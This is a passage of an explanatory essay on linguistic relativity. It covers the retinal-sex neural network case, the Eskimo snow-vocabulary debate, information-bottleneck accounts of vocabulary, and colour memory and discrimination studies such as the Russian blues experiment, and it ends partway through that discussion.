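# Teaching people distinctions they have no words for: the evidence from linguistic relativity, category training and machine-learned concepts

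## What it means to lack a word for something

Linguistic relativity is the claim that the language people speak influences how they perceive, remember and reason. Its modern form goes back to the American linguist Edward Sapir and to Benjamin Lee Whorf, who investigated fires for an insurance company and studied linguistics under Sapir. Many writers call it the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, a label Harry Hoijer coined in 1954, after both men had died. Interest has grown since. Athanasopoulos and Casaponsa's *The Whorfian Brain* reports that Whorf's collected papers received 86 citations a year in the 1980s and 420 a year in the 2010s.

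The claim matters for teaching because teachers sometimes have to convey a distinction the learner has no words for, and different versions of linguistic relativity make very different predictions about how well this will work.

In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on 84,743 photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The network gave the person's reported sex correctly for 86.5% of test photographs from the same database and for 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Clinicians knew of no distinct difference between male and female retinas. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues found that 26 ophthalmologists did no better at the task than chance or 31 non-experts.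 So a doctor can look at two photographs that the network puts in different groups and have no word for whatever separates them. The words "male" and "female" name the patients, not the visible difference. Heat maps of the image regions that influence the network's answer have not identified that difference either, according to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026).

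### Four abilities

A doctor in this position might be unable to tell the two photographs apart (discrimination), put a new photograph in the right group (sorting), name the group, or reason with the concept, for instance by working out what to expect if the difference faded with age. People debating language and thought often confuse these abilities, and the field's vocabulary makes this easy. Harnad (1987), in *Psychophysical and cognitive aspects of categorical perception*, used "sorting" for any differential response to a category, from detecting it to describing it in words.

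People can tell apart more things than they have names for. For example, anyone can find two greens that look different, as Winawer and Witthoft (2020) point out in *Effects of Color Terms on Color Perception and Cognition*. Differences between speech sounds can be harder to perceive. Japanese does not use the contrast between /r/ and /l/, and adult Japanese speakers are worse than English speakers at hearing it, but they still do better than guessing.

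It is less obvious whether people can sort colours without being able to name them. Some of the best evidence comes from RDS, a man whose stroke cut off the colour regions of his brain from its language regions. In *Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming*, Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues (2019) found that RDS named only 34% of coloured patches correctly, compared with 93% for comparable healthy people. They then showed him two discs at a time, one with two shades from a single category, such as two blues, and the other with colours from two categories, such as brown and red. Asked to pick the disc whose colours belonged together, he was right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for healthy people of the same age.

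Psychologists call this a forced-choice task, because the person must choose from a fixed set of answers. Its chance level *c* is the score expected from pure guessing, which is 1/*n* with *n* equally likely answers, and so 50% here. One common correction, (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), rescales a raw score *p* so that guessing gives 0% and a perfect score gives 100%. For sorting, the corrected scores were 60% for RDS and 80% for the healthy group. When RDS heard a colour name and had to find the disc that contained it, using the same discs, his raw score was 76%, close to his 80% for sorting. Healthy people scored 99% on that task, however, so the corrected scores are 52% for RDS and 98% for them. Most of the damage was to the link between colours and names. RDS's success on a given pair in one task also did not predict his success on it in the other. But RDS is only one patient, and he had five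 decades of experience with colour words, so the result shows that sorting can survive the loss of names, but not that it can develop without them.

Athanasopoulos and Casaponsa, however, describe another patient, who had anomia, a loss of words after brain damage, and could still group objects by kind or theme but had trouble grouping them by colour. They also report a study of twelve such patients, who found it easier to select all the farm animals in an array than all the green objects. Farm animals resemble one another in many ways, while green objects share a single property, and a word may help people focus on that property and ignore the rest. If so, words should matter more for something like the retinal difference, which is probably subtle and surrounded by irrelevant detail, than for the difference between cows and chairs.

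People can also have words for distinctions they cannot perceive. Patients with achromatopsia, a loss of colour vision through brain damage, cannot discriminate hues, yet some of them can name some colours, as Rizzo and Barton note in *Color Anomia and Agnosia*. People can even understand words for things they have never experienced. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that nobody can understand the word "cheese" without a nonlinguistic acquaintance with cheese. The linguist Roman Jakobson replied in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* that nobody has ever consumed nectar or ambrosia, yet readers of myths understand both words.

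So a teacher's test of one ability is poor evidence about another. A student may be able to define a term but not apply it. Another may sort the training pictures flawlessly because they have memorised them, so the better studies test transfer, which is correct use of the distinction on new cases or in a new task. Studies also need enough trials to distinguish learning from guessing. On a two-choice test, a guesser scores at least 60% about one time in four with 20 trials, but only about three times in a thousand with 200.

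### What the strong and weak forms predict

Whorf's best-known sentence, "We dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages," comes from *Science and Linguistics* (1940). There he proposed a new principle of relativity, that the same physical evidence leads observers to the same picture of the universe only if their linguistic backgrounds are similar, "or can in some way be calibrated". Many readers have drawn from such passages the strong form of linguistic relativity, linguistic determinism, which holds that people cannot think what their language cannot say. If determinism is true, a teacher cannot explain a missing distinction to learners while they keep to their old language, because any explanation would have to use the categories that leave it out. *Linguistic relativity* (Wolff and Holmes, 2010) describes a version in which language overwrites abilities that people already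 had, much as infants stop noticing speech sounds that their language does not use. Under that version, showing learners examples would also fail, because they would have lost the ability to notice the difference.

The remark about calibration is hard to reconcile with determinism. So is Whorf's practice, since his 1940 essay explains the categories of Hopi, a Native American language, to English readers in English.

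Most scholars now reject the strong form. One reason is that people who name things differently can still judge them alike. Wolff and Holmes cite a study in which speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese named common storage containers quite differently but judged their similarity in much the same way. They also argue that if people thought entirely in words, nobody could coin a word for a new concept, because nobody could imagine its meaning beforehand. Strictly, that argument counts against the view that thought is language. A determinist can hold that language shapes thought but is separate from it, but would still have to explain how the coiner got outside the existing categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* notes that Greek speakers, who must choose between a word for light blue and a word for dark blue, react faster when they categorise the two, but that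 English speakers can still see the difference.

The weaker forms are a family of claims rather than one, and they differ in what they imply for a learner.

Whorf himself wrote mostly about habit. Whorf (1941), in *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language*, recalled from his insurance work that people took great care around full gasoline drums and smoked around "empty" ones, which were perhaps more dangerous because they held explosive vapour. Those workers could have understood a sentence about vapour. The word "empty", on Whorf's account, led them to act as though there was no hazard. (It is an anecdote, and the workers may just not have known about the vapour, whatever the drums were called.)

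A related claim is that language affects what people pay attention to. Jakobson held that languages differ in what their speakers must express, and hardly at all in what they can express. To translate "I hired a worker", a Russian speaker has to know whether the hiring was completed and whether the worker was a man or a woman. An English speaker can answer both questions but seldom needs to. If language affects only habit and attention, teaching a new distinction should be slow. The learner would understand the explanation at once but keep overlooking the distinction, because nothing in everyday speech calls for it.

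The psychologist Dan Slobin proposed that language has an influence he called "thinking for speaking", which lasts only while a person is putting thoughts into words. English speakers tend to use verbs that give the manner of a movement ("jog", "roll"), while Greek speakers tend to use verbs that give its path ("enter", "exit"). In an eye-tracking study that Wolff and Holmes describe, Greek speakers who were about to describe a scene looked more at the path than English speakers did. When both groups simply watched, their eye movements were largely the same until the end of the scene. On Slobin's account, someone who lacks a word for a distinction is only less practised at talking about it.

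Words may also help memory, since a person who stores both a shade and its name has two ways to recall it. They may also help in the moment, when people silently name what they see and use the name to decide. Researchers usually test for silent naming with verbal interference, in which participants repeat digits or syllables during the main task to keep the language system busy. If an advantage disappears under verbal interference but remains during an equally demanding nonverbal task, it probably depended on silent naming. Winawer and Witthoft interpret such a disappearance as a sign that words affected decisions, strategy or memory rather than early perception. On these accounts too, the learner only lacks practice, and a new label might help almost immediately.

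A label can also give people another way to reason. Wolff and Holmes give the example of working out which way the last gear in an interlocking row turns if the first turns clockwise. People can imagine each gear in turn, or they can notice that odd and even gears turn in opposite directions and count. The second method is quicker and may depend on the words "odd" and "even". If it does, a learner without those words would see everything the teacher sees but reason more slowly.

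One training study bears directly on whether distinctions people have no words for are impossible to learn or just slow to learn. Athanasopoulos and Albright showed English speakers a clip of, say, a woman walking towards a house, and asked which of two other clips matched it: one in which she went inside, or one with no particular destination. English speakers tend to choose the clip without a destination and German speakers the one with it, a difference that researchers trace to grammar. Some participants got feedback that rewarded the English pattern, and others got feedback that rewarded the German one. As Athanasopoulos and Casaponsa report, the English pattern was easier to learn under normal conditions. Under verbal interference, people learned the English pattern less well, while those learning the German pattern improved steadily until the two groups were statistically alike. This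 counts against linguistic determinism, but only mildly, because English speakers already have the words for arriving at a house and only had to change a preference.

Much of the later evidence concerns categorical perception. Goldstone and Hendrickson (2010), in *Categorical Perception*, define it as people's better discrimination between things from different categories than between things from the same category, when the physical differences are equal. That last condition is hard to meet. Two colours may have different names because they already looked very different, so an experimenter needs to know how different they would look if nobody had named them. Training offers one way round this problem, since the experimenter can measure the same people before and after they learn a category. But practice alone can also sharpen the senses, and a lasting improvement of this kind, which psychologists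 call perceptual learning, may not need words.

### How speakers fill a gap

Linguists say that a language has a lexical gap where it has no single established word for a distinction. Dutch *gezelligheid*, roughly the warmth of pleasant company, leaves one in English, and so does German *Schadenfreude*, or did until English speakers borrowed it. A gap in the dictionary is common and usually harmless. (The popular claim about Eskimo words for snow is about gaps of this kind, while Whorf cared more about grammar.)

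Jakobson wrote that a language lacking a word can use a loanword, a word-for-word translation of the foreign term, a newly coined word, an old word with a shifted meaning, or a phrase. When the Chukchi of northeast Siberia acquired a written language, they rendered "screw" as "rotating nail", "steel" as "hard iron" and "chalk" as "writing soap". Extending an old word to a new meaning can lead to mistakes. The Russian word *syr* is the standard translation of "cheese", but it does not cover cottage cheese, so a learner who treats the two words as equivalent will misclassify some foods.

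In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) grant that a long enough description might convey any concept, but they argue for coining words because a short word is easier to use and to combine. Speakers who have "house", for example, can make "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a fair argument about convenience, but it doesn't support linguistic determinism.

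"Rotating nail" works because the speaker knows what a screw is and the listener already knows about nails and rotation. Nobody can supply such a phrase for the retinal photographs, because nobody knows which visible property to describe. The teacher can only show examples, and examples are ambiguous. Jakobson remarked that pointing at a box of camembert will not tell a stranger whether "cheese" means this specimen, any camembert, any milk product, or any food. Giving many examples, with feedback on each guess, can narrow the possibilities, but it takes time.

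### Features without names

The same difficulty arises inside AI systems. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and researchers call a pattern in those numbers a feature if it responds to some property of the input or influences the output. Some features match ordinary words, but many may not, since nothing in training requires a network to divide the world as people do. A familiar label can hide the mismatch. Hewitt and colleagues warn that a "sentiment neuron" probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. One response is to coin words for the machine as well. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new word to a language model and train only the numbers that represent it, until the word stands for a chosen concept. An unnamed feature can matter a good deal to an overseer, a person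 who must judge what an AI system is doing and whether it is acceptable. On the hospital photographs, the retinal network was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision. A doctor who did not know what the network responds to could hardly have predicted which patients it would get wrong.

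## What counting words can and cannot show: the case of snow

If a missing word were a reliable sign of a missing ability, teachers could learn from a dictionary what their students are able to grasp. Many people have reasoned in this way from the claim that Eskimos have dozens or hundreds of words for snow. ("Eskimo" is an older name covering both the Inuit and the Yupik peoples. Some people find it derogatory, but it is hard to avoid in describing this debate.)

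### How four words became a hundred

The anthropologist Franz Boas had lived among the Inuit of Baffin Island and learned their language. In 1911 he listed four of their terms: *aput* for snow on the ground, *qana* for falling snow, *piqsirpoq* for drifting snow and *qimuqsuq* for a snowdrift. He did not suggest that four was a large number. Kaplan (2003) points out in *Inuit Snow Terms* that the list appears in a passage about how differently languages classify things, not in Boas's section on the influence of environment on language. English has unrelated words for lakes, rivers, rain and dew, which another language might derive from one word for water. Inuit speakers similarly had unrelated words for kinds of snow.

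Boas wrote that such groupings "must to a certain extent depend upon the chief interests of a people". Regier, Carstensen and Kemp (2016), in *Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment*, take this remark to be the real point of his snow example. Boas can therefore be read as saying either that languages group things arbitrarily or that they group them according to people's needs. He was not claiming, on either reading, that Inuit people could perceive things that others could not.

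Whorf came closer to saying that in his 1940 essay. English speakers, he wrote, use one word for falling snow, snow on the ground, hard-packed snow, slushy snow and wind-driven snow, and to an Eskimo a word that covered them all would be "almost unthinkable". He cited no Eskimo words and no source. (He also passed over the English words "slush" and "blizzard".)

Two popular books of the late 1950s, Edward Hall's *The Silent Language* and Roger Brown's *Words and Things*, repeated the example. Journalists then gave their own word counts, nine in one article and a hundred in a 1984 *New York Times* editorial. According to Kaplan, the people who repeated the story had not consulted Inuit speakers or the published dictionaries.

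The anthropologist Laura Martin traced this history in a 1982 talk and a short 1986 report in *American Anthropologist*. She pointed out that "Eskimo" refers to several languages and that counting words in them is almost pointless, for reasons given below. In a footnote, she added that these languages seem to have only two roots for snow itself, one for snow in the air and one for snow on the ground, which she compared to the English "snow" and "flake". The linguist Geoffrey Pullum made her work famous with a comic 1989 essay, "The Great Eskimo Vocabulary Hoax".

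The debunkers made mistakes too. Martin relied on a dictionary of West Greenlandic, which is the exception among Eskimo languages. Kaplan reports that the others have three basic roots, for falling snow, fallen snow and snow on the ground. He also objects to counting "flake" as an English root for snow, since paint and dandruff come in flakes too. By Martin's own rule, English has one root for snow and most Eskimo languages have three. Pullum's essay, as Kaplan quotes it, flatly denied that Eskimos have lots of different words for snow, but Pullum later wrote in Language Log's *Bad science reporting again* (2013) that the essay was mainly satire and that he had not meant to establish any such negative claim. *On "Eskimo Words for Snow"* (Cichocki and Kilarski, 2010) also criticises the theory and method of the debunkings.

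### What counts as a word

Speakers of Inuit and Yupik languages build long words by adding suffixes to a root. The Inuktitut word *tusaatsiarunnanngittualuujunga* means "I can't hear very well". Speakers put most such words together as they talk, so no dictionary could list them all. Counting every possible Inuktitut word about snow would be like counting every possible English sentence about snow.

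Linguists therefore prefer to count lexemes, which are roughly dictionary entries. "Speaks", "spoke" and "spoken" are three words but one lexeme. *Counting Eskimo words for snow* (Woodbury, 1991) uses a dictionary of Central Alaskan Yupik to list lexemes for fifteen snow-related meanings, including snowflakes, crusted snow, snow floating on water and snow carved into blocks. Sixteen of these lexemes are nouns. A Yupik noun can have about 280 inflected forms, so counting forms would give some 4,500 snow words from the nouns alone.

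Woodbury calls even the figure of fifteen somewhat arbitrary. A counter must decide whether to include synonyms, whether "frost" and "to be frosty" are one item or two, and what to do with words known in only one district. For comparison, he listed more than twenty English snow lexemes, including "flurry", "powder", "hardpack" and "sleet". Several are compounds, such as "snow fort", which a stricter counter would exclude.

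It is also unclear which words are about snow. Pullum mentions *kavisik*, which in some dialects means snow with a herring-scale pattern left by refrozen rain, but its root appears to mean "herring". The Greenlandic *illuksaq* means house-building material of any sort, though some writers have cited it as "snow suitable for building an igloo". In Alaskan Inupiaq, *mapsa* originally meant "spleen", and came to mean an overhanging ledge of snow because a spleen overhangs other organs.

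Excluding all words with such histories seems too strict, since English would then lose "powder". Kaplan finds that Inupiaq still has an extensive snow and ice vocabulary after the exclusions, including terms such as *pukak* (granular snow) that have no obvious link to a more basic root. The truth is probably somewhere between the hoax and the debunking. But a count means little unless the counter applies the same rule to both languages.

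### Three attempts at better evidence

In 2010 the anthropologist Igor Krupnik and the geographer Ludger Müller-Wille reviewed the recorded vocabulary of about ten Inuit and Yupik dialects. They concluded that several do have more terms for snow than English, with at least 53 in the dialect of Nunavik in northern Quebec. They also thought the debate should have been about sea ice, for which Eskimo languages tend to have more words than they have for snow. The Sámi of Norway may have the richest snow vocabulary. Pullum replied that nobody had ever doubted what Boas actually wrote, and that many supposed snow terms raise the herring problem.

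The argument over individual dialects could continue indefinitely, and even settling it would not show whether the Inuit case was a fluke. Regier and colleagues turned instead to another of Whorf's remarks, that Aztec speakers use one form for ice and snow. If vocabulary follows need, languages that use one word for both should be spoken mostly in warm places. This is easy to check around the world because it only requires looking up two words in each language.

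In a sample of 50 languages from library reference works, chosen to cover as many language families as possible, 13 used the same form for ice and snow. In a larger online collection, 21 languages merged the two and 145 kept them apart. In the library sample, the estimated probability that a language merges them, after allowing for related languages, was 9% at the average temperature associated with English (8.7°C) and 31% at that of Nahuatl, the Aztec language (21.8°C). In the online collection, the corresponding estimates were 3% and 26%.

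Languages that use one word for both ice and snow are found in warm regions, while languages that separate them are found everywhere. Some warm-region languages, such as Kâte, appear to have borrowed the distinction from a colonial language. Warm-region languages might also have broader categories in general, for reasons unrelated to ice. To test this, Regier and colleagues ran the same analysis on hundreds of other pairs of meanings that some languages merge. Only two pairs, man and male animal, and air and wind, had a statistically stronger link with warmth than ice and snow did.

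It still has to be shown that people in colder climates have more need to talk about snow, and Pullum had raised a good objection to this. He suggested that people who live surrounded by snow perhaps take it for granted, since "even beach bums have only one word for sand". Regier and colleagues checked how often people mentioned ice or snow on Twitter. People in colder places mentioned them more, both across 18 languages and across 25 urban areas in the United States. This answers the objection for Twitter users, but it is little evidence of how traditional Inuit hunters talked.

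In a much larger later study, *A computational analysis of lexical elaboration across languages* (2025), Khishigsuren and colleagues assembled 1,574 bilingual dictionaries between English and 616 other languages. They used the dictionaries to check 163 earlier claims of "lexical elaboration", which means having many words related to a concept. One such claim was that Mongolian has many words about horses. The dictionaries supported 147 of the claims.

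In *Do Inuit languages really have many words for snow?*, an account of their own study, Kemp, Vylomova and colleagues (2025) report that Eastern Canadian Inuktitut scored highest for snow among the 616 languages. The other two Inuit languages in the sample also scored high. The top twenty included Central Alaskan Yupik and several other Alaskan languages, along with Japanese and Scots, which has *feughter* for a sudden, slight fall of snow.

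Scientific American's *Linguists Find Proof of Sweeping Language Pattern Once Deemed a ‘Hoax’* (2025) explains that these scores measure the share of a dictionary that a concept takes up, not the number of words for it. Many of the dictionaries were under copyright, so the researchers could only see how often each English word appeared in them. Using a share partly solves the problem of long words, because a language whose speakers can build endless words about everything gains no special advantage for snow. But *kikalukpok*, "noisy walking on hard snow", raises the score although it is a word for walking, and an example sentence that happens to mention snow can raise it too.

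The scores also depend on who wrote the dictionaries. Some are centuries old and reflect what missionaries or traders wanted to translate. An editor who had heard the story about Eskimos and snow might well have collected snow words more carefully, which would make the result partly circular. So I think the ranking is good evidence that Inuit dictionaries give snow unusual prominence, but weaker evidence about everyday speech.

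Climate alone also doesn't explain how much vocabulary a language has for snow or rain. Some of the languages that rank highest for rain vocabulary come from southern Africa, where rainfall is only moderate. Kemp and colleagues suggest that people there talk about rain even when it isn't raining, because they depend on it. East Taa, for example, has a respectful form of address to thunder for bringing rain.

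### Efficient communication

Regier and colleagues explain such patterns with a theory of efficient communication. Words for finer distinctions help listeners tell more precisely what a speaker means, but give people more to learn and remember. An extra word is therefore worth having only if people need the distinction often enough.

One mathematical version is the information bottleneck, which Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby applied to colour words in 2018. It gives each vocabulary a score, and the lower the score, the more efficient the vocabulary:

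*F* = *I*(*M*;*W*) − *β* × *I*(*W*;*U*)

*M* is what the speaker has in mind, *W* is the word the speaker chooses, and *U* is the actual state of the world. *I* stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The first term, *I*(*M*;*W*), measures the complexity of the vocabulary, and *I*(*W*;*U*) measures how much a listener learns about the world from the word. The number *β* sets how much weight a bit of accuracy gets relative to a bit of complexity. The formula accounts for need through the probability that each meaning comes up.

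Suppose people talk only about ice and snow, there is a 90% chance that whichever one a speaker has in mind is really there, and *β* is 2. If one word covers both, it carries no information, so both terms are zero and *F* = 0.

If they have two words, and ice and snow come up equally often, the word reveals which of the two the speaker has in mind, so complexity is 1 bit. The listener starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about what is there. After hearing the word, the listener is left with a 90/10 chance, which has 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the word has removed 0.531 bits. The score is 1 − 2 × 0.531, or about −0.06, which makes two words slightly better than one.

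If snow comes up only 5% of the time, complexity falls to 0.286 bits. The chance that snow is really there is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, so the listener starts with 0.584 bits of uncertainty. The word again leaves 0.469 bits, so it removes only 0.115. The score is 0.286 − 2 × 0.115, or about +0.06, and one word is now better. The speakers can tell ice from snow exactly as well as before, but they have less use for the second word.

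The example leaves out everything else people talk about. If ice and snow both become rare compared with other topics, and nobody confuses them with anything else, the advantages and disadvantages of a second word shrink together. If two words were slightly better than one, they still are, but by a tiny margin. To explain why languages in warm regions use one word for both, we also have to assume either that speakers stop making a distinction when little depends on it, or that each word takes a fixed amount of effort to learn and remember, however rarely it is used. Regier and colleagues' verbal explanation is closer to the second.

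Other studies also link words to need. *Usage frequency predicts lexicalization across languages*, by Khishigsuren, Mollica and colleagues, examined more than a thousand concepts and found that languages are more likely to have words for those that people mention often. Khishigsuren's *Universal constraints on lexicalisation* (2025) adds that frequency predicted this better than concreteness did. Thomas Brochhagen and colleagues analysed 1,995 languages and concluded that people tend to create new words where reusing old ones would cause ambiguity, according to a UPF press release, *Why do both birds and planes have wings* (2026).

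### From vocabulary to mind

In this theory, the environment affects what people need to say, which in turn affects their vocabulary. The theory does not address whether vocabulary then affects perception. The results on snow would look the same whether everyone saw snow alike or Whorf was right, so they cannot be used to decide between the forms of linguistic relativity.

Differences among speakers of one language are more informative. Kaplan notes that many Inupiaq speakers do not know the specialised snow and ice terms, such as *piqaluyak*, glacial ice from a river. Elders and hunters are most likely to know them. Hunters have reason to learn the differences between kinds of snow and ice whether or not they have names, because misjudging the ground can have severe consequences. Pullum similarly pointed out that English-speaking printers have names for fonts, and horse breeders have names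 for kinds of horse, that their neighbours never use.

English-speaking skiers are another such group. They talk about powder and hardpack, and English has borrowed *firn* from German, *névé* from French and *sastrugi* from Russian for other kinds of snow. Growing up with the general word "snow" evidently did not stop people from adopting these terms. But a list of skiers' vocabulary cannot show whether they learn to recognise these kinds of snow mostly by skiing, picking up the words along the way, or whether the words direct their attention to differences they would otherwise miss.

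A phrase such as the Chukchi "rotating nail" can often fill a gap in vocabulary. Bilingual dictionaries explain thousands of foreign words this way, such as the Marshallese *jatbo*, "smell of damp clothing". But phrases may still work less well than words in practice. Rissman, Liu and Lupyan argue in *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication* that gaps make communication harder, using the example of the Chinese word *tiáowèipǐn*, roughly "ingredients used to season food while cooking", which has no English equivalent.

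A vocabulary can also lack a word for more than one reason, and a dictionary does not show which reason applies. English speakers have no everyday word for the smell of damp clothing because they seldom need one, although most would recognise the smell. Doctors have no word for the visible difference between male and female retinas because they had not noticed it.

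## Comparing speakers whose languages divide colours differently

To find out whether vocabulary affects perception, researchers have compared how speakers of different languages respond to the same things. They have studied colour most, because shades vary continuously, languages divide them differently, and experimenters can measure how far apart two shades are, though less exactly than many researchers once assumed.

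### Shared patterns of naming

In the 1960s many scholars believed that languages divided up colours arbitrarily. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay challenged this in 1969 with a study of 20 languages. They focused on basic colour terms, which are roughly the common words that can describe anything and do not name a kind of another colour. "Crimson" is excluded because it is a kind of red, and "blond" because it mostly describes hair. Berlin and Kay concluded that languages have between two and eleven basic colour categories and add them in a partly fixed order. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) note in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* that Berlin and Kay thought Russian might be an exception with twelve, because it has separate basic terms for dark blue (*sinij*) and light blue (*goluboj*).

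Most of Berlin and Kay's speakers lived around San Francisco and also knew English, which may have made their languages look more alike than they are. The later World Color Survey largely answered this objection. Its fieldworkers interviewed speakers of 110 unwritten languages in the speakers' home communities, and similar patterns appeared.

Differences in naming may also have causes outside language. *Colour Categorization and its Effect on Perception* (Štěpánková and Urbánek, 2021) describes Lindsey and Brown's study of 203 languages. Languages with a single word for green and blue tended to come from places near the equator, where people get more ultraviolet light. That light yellows the lens of the eye, which makes blue look greener. If Lindsey and Brown are right, some people lack a word for blue because of how they see, which is the reverse of what Whorf proposed.

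### Remembering a colour

The psychologist Eleanor Heider, later known as Eleanor Rosch, asked whether people with few colour words remember colours differently. In the early 1970s she worked with the Dani of the New Guinea highlands, whose language has two basic colour terms, one mostly for dark and cool colours and one mostly for light and warm ones. She showed Dani and American participants a coloured chip for five seconds, waited half a minute, and asked them to find it among 160 chips. The Dani made more mistakes, but both groups did best with focal colours, the shades that English speakers consider the best examples of red, blue and so on. The Dani had no words for most of these shades. Heider concluded that colour memory depends on the visual system more than on vocabulary.

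John Lucy and Richard Shweder objected in 1979 that the focal chips were easier to pick out from their neighbours in Heider's array, whatever anyone called them. In 2000, Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff reported contrary results from the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, who have five basic colour terms. The Berinmo tended to choose focal chips whether or not they were correct, and once the researchers allowed for this, the advantage for focal colours disappeared. The pattern of Berinmo speakers' colour confusions also matched their own colour naming more closely than it matched the pattern of English speakers' confusions.

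Roberson's team also used a simpler test, which Cibelli, Xu and colleagues (2016) describe in *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*. A person briefly sees one colour, then is shown that colour and a slightly different one and has to pick out the colour they saw. English speakers did better when the two colours lay on opposite sides of the border between green and blue. Berinmo speakers did better at the border between *wor* (roughly yellow, orange and brown) and *nol* (roughly green, blue and purple), which runs through colours that English speakers call green. Roberson later found a similar pattern among the Himba of Namibia, who then also had five basic terms.

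This is stronger evidence than a difference in overall scores. The Dani might have scored lower than Americans because they had less practice with tests, but practice doesn't easily explain why English speakers did better at one border and Berinmo speakers did better at another.

The task still tests memory, though. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 1994 that such results were banal, because a name just gives people a second way to remember a colour.

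### Why memory errors follow words

Cibelli and colleagues give a more exact account, using what psychologists call the category adjustment model. On this account, someone trying to remember a colour has two pieces of evidence. One is a blurred memory trace of the shade, and the other is the knowledge that it was, say, green. The person's best estimate is an average of the two, in which the more precise evidence counts for more:

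*R* = *w* × *S* + (1 − *w*) × *C*, where *w* = *K* / (*K* + *N*)

*R* is the colour as the person reconstructs it, *S* is the shade they saw, and *C* is the centre of the category, its most typical shade. *K* is the variance of the category, or how widely its shades spread around the centre. *N* is the variance of the memory trace, or how blurred it is. When *N* is small, *w* is close to 1 and people rely on what they saw. As *N* grows, *w* falls and the reconstructed colour moves towards *C*.

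Suppose the centre of green is at 30 on a hue scale, the centre of blue is at 70 and the border between them is at 50. In this example, two greens are at 38 and 46 and a blue is at 54, so neighbouring shades are 8 steps apart, and *K* is 100.

While the colours are in view, *N* might be only 1. Then *w* is 100/101, or 0.99, and the reconstructed shades are 37.9, 45.8 and 54.2. The gap between the two greens is 7.9 steps and the gap across the border is 8.3, so they are nearly the same.

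After a delay, *N* might rise to 25. Now *w* is 100/125, or 0.8, and the shades become 36.4, 42.8 and 57.2. The gap between the greens has shrunk to 6.4 steps, while the gap across the border has grown to 14.4. (In the full model, a shade near the border counts partly as green and partly as blue, so the effect there is smaller.)

The model also predicts that two greens are easier to tell apart when the person saw the more typical one first. Suppose someone sees the green at 46 and must then choose between 46 and 38. Their reconstruction, 42.8, is 3.2 steps from the right answer and 4.8 from the wrong one, so they will often make mistakes. If they see the green at 38 instead, their reconstruction is 1.6 steps from the right answer and 9.6 from the wrong one. Hanley and Roberson found this asymmetry when they reanalysed data from English, Berinmo and Himba speakers. Pinker's explanation does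 not predict it, because both shades have the same name.

Cibelli and colleagues also tested the model by asking English speakers to recreate blues and greens on a colour wheel, either with the original in view or after a short delay. Errors were larger after the delay. They also fitted the model to Roberson's results, then swapped the two languages' colour categories. The model's errors were smaller when it used the speakers' own categories. For the Berinmo results, the average squared error was 0.0017 with Berinmo categories and 0.0080 with English ones. For the English results, it was 0.0006 with English categories and 0.0019 with Berinmo ones.

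If the model is right, words should matter most when people are unsure what they saw, and hardly at all when they can see clearly. Cibelli and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some experiments find effects of language and others don't. Researchers could also use it to excuse any failed replication, unless they measure people's uncertainty separately.

### Matching colours in plain view

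In 1984, Kay and the anthropologist Willett Kempton tried to remove memory from the test. They compared speakers of English with speakers of Tarahumara, a language of northern Mexico that has one word, *siyóname*, for green and blue. They showed people three chips and asked which was most different from the others. English speakers exaggerated differences across the border between green and blue, and Tarahumara speakers did not.

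Kay and Kempton suspected that the English speakers were silently naming the chips to help them decide, so they built a box with a sliding cover that showed only two of the three chips at a time. People saw the middle chip first as the greener of one pair and then as the bluer of the other, so neither name could settle the question. With this arrangement, English speakers stopped exaggerating the difference, so they had evidently been able to judge the shades without the names.

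"Which is most different?" has no right answer, so people may have used the names only because they needed some way to choose. *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) used a task with a right answer. People saw a blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the two matched it exactly. All three squares stayed on the screen until they answered. The wrong square differed from the matching one by either two steps (near) or four steps (far) on a scale of 20 blues.

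The researchers recruited 26 Russian speakers and 24 English speakers around Boston and analysed results from 21 of each. People also did the matching task while silently rehearsing eight digits (verbal interference) and while remembering a pattern of black squares in a grid (spatial interference). At the end, each person sorted the 20 blues into light and dark (*goluboj* and *sinij* for the Russian speakers) to show where their own border lay. The table gives average response times in milliseconds for near colours.

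| Condition | Russian speakers, across the border | Russian speakers, same side | English speakers, across the border | English speakers, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other task | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Remembering a grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Rehearsing digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the two colours had different Russian names than when they shared one. They kept most of this advantage while remembering a grid but lost it while rehearsing digits. English speakers had no reliable advantage in any condition, and neither group had an advantage when the colours were far apart. Winawer and colleagues concluded that Russian speakers use the colour words while deciding, rather than having permanently sharper vision at the border between the two categories.

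The evidence is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. Several important comparisons were only just statistically significant, with *p*-values between 0.036 and 0.049. When the colours were similar and there was no second task, Russian speakers were also less accurate with colours from different categories (87%) than with colours from the same category (93%), so they may have been trading accuracy for speed. Winawer and colleagues concluded from further analyses that such a trade-off could not explain the difference between the groups.

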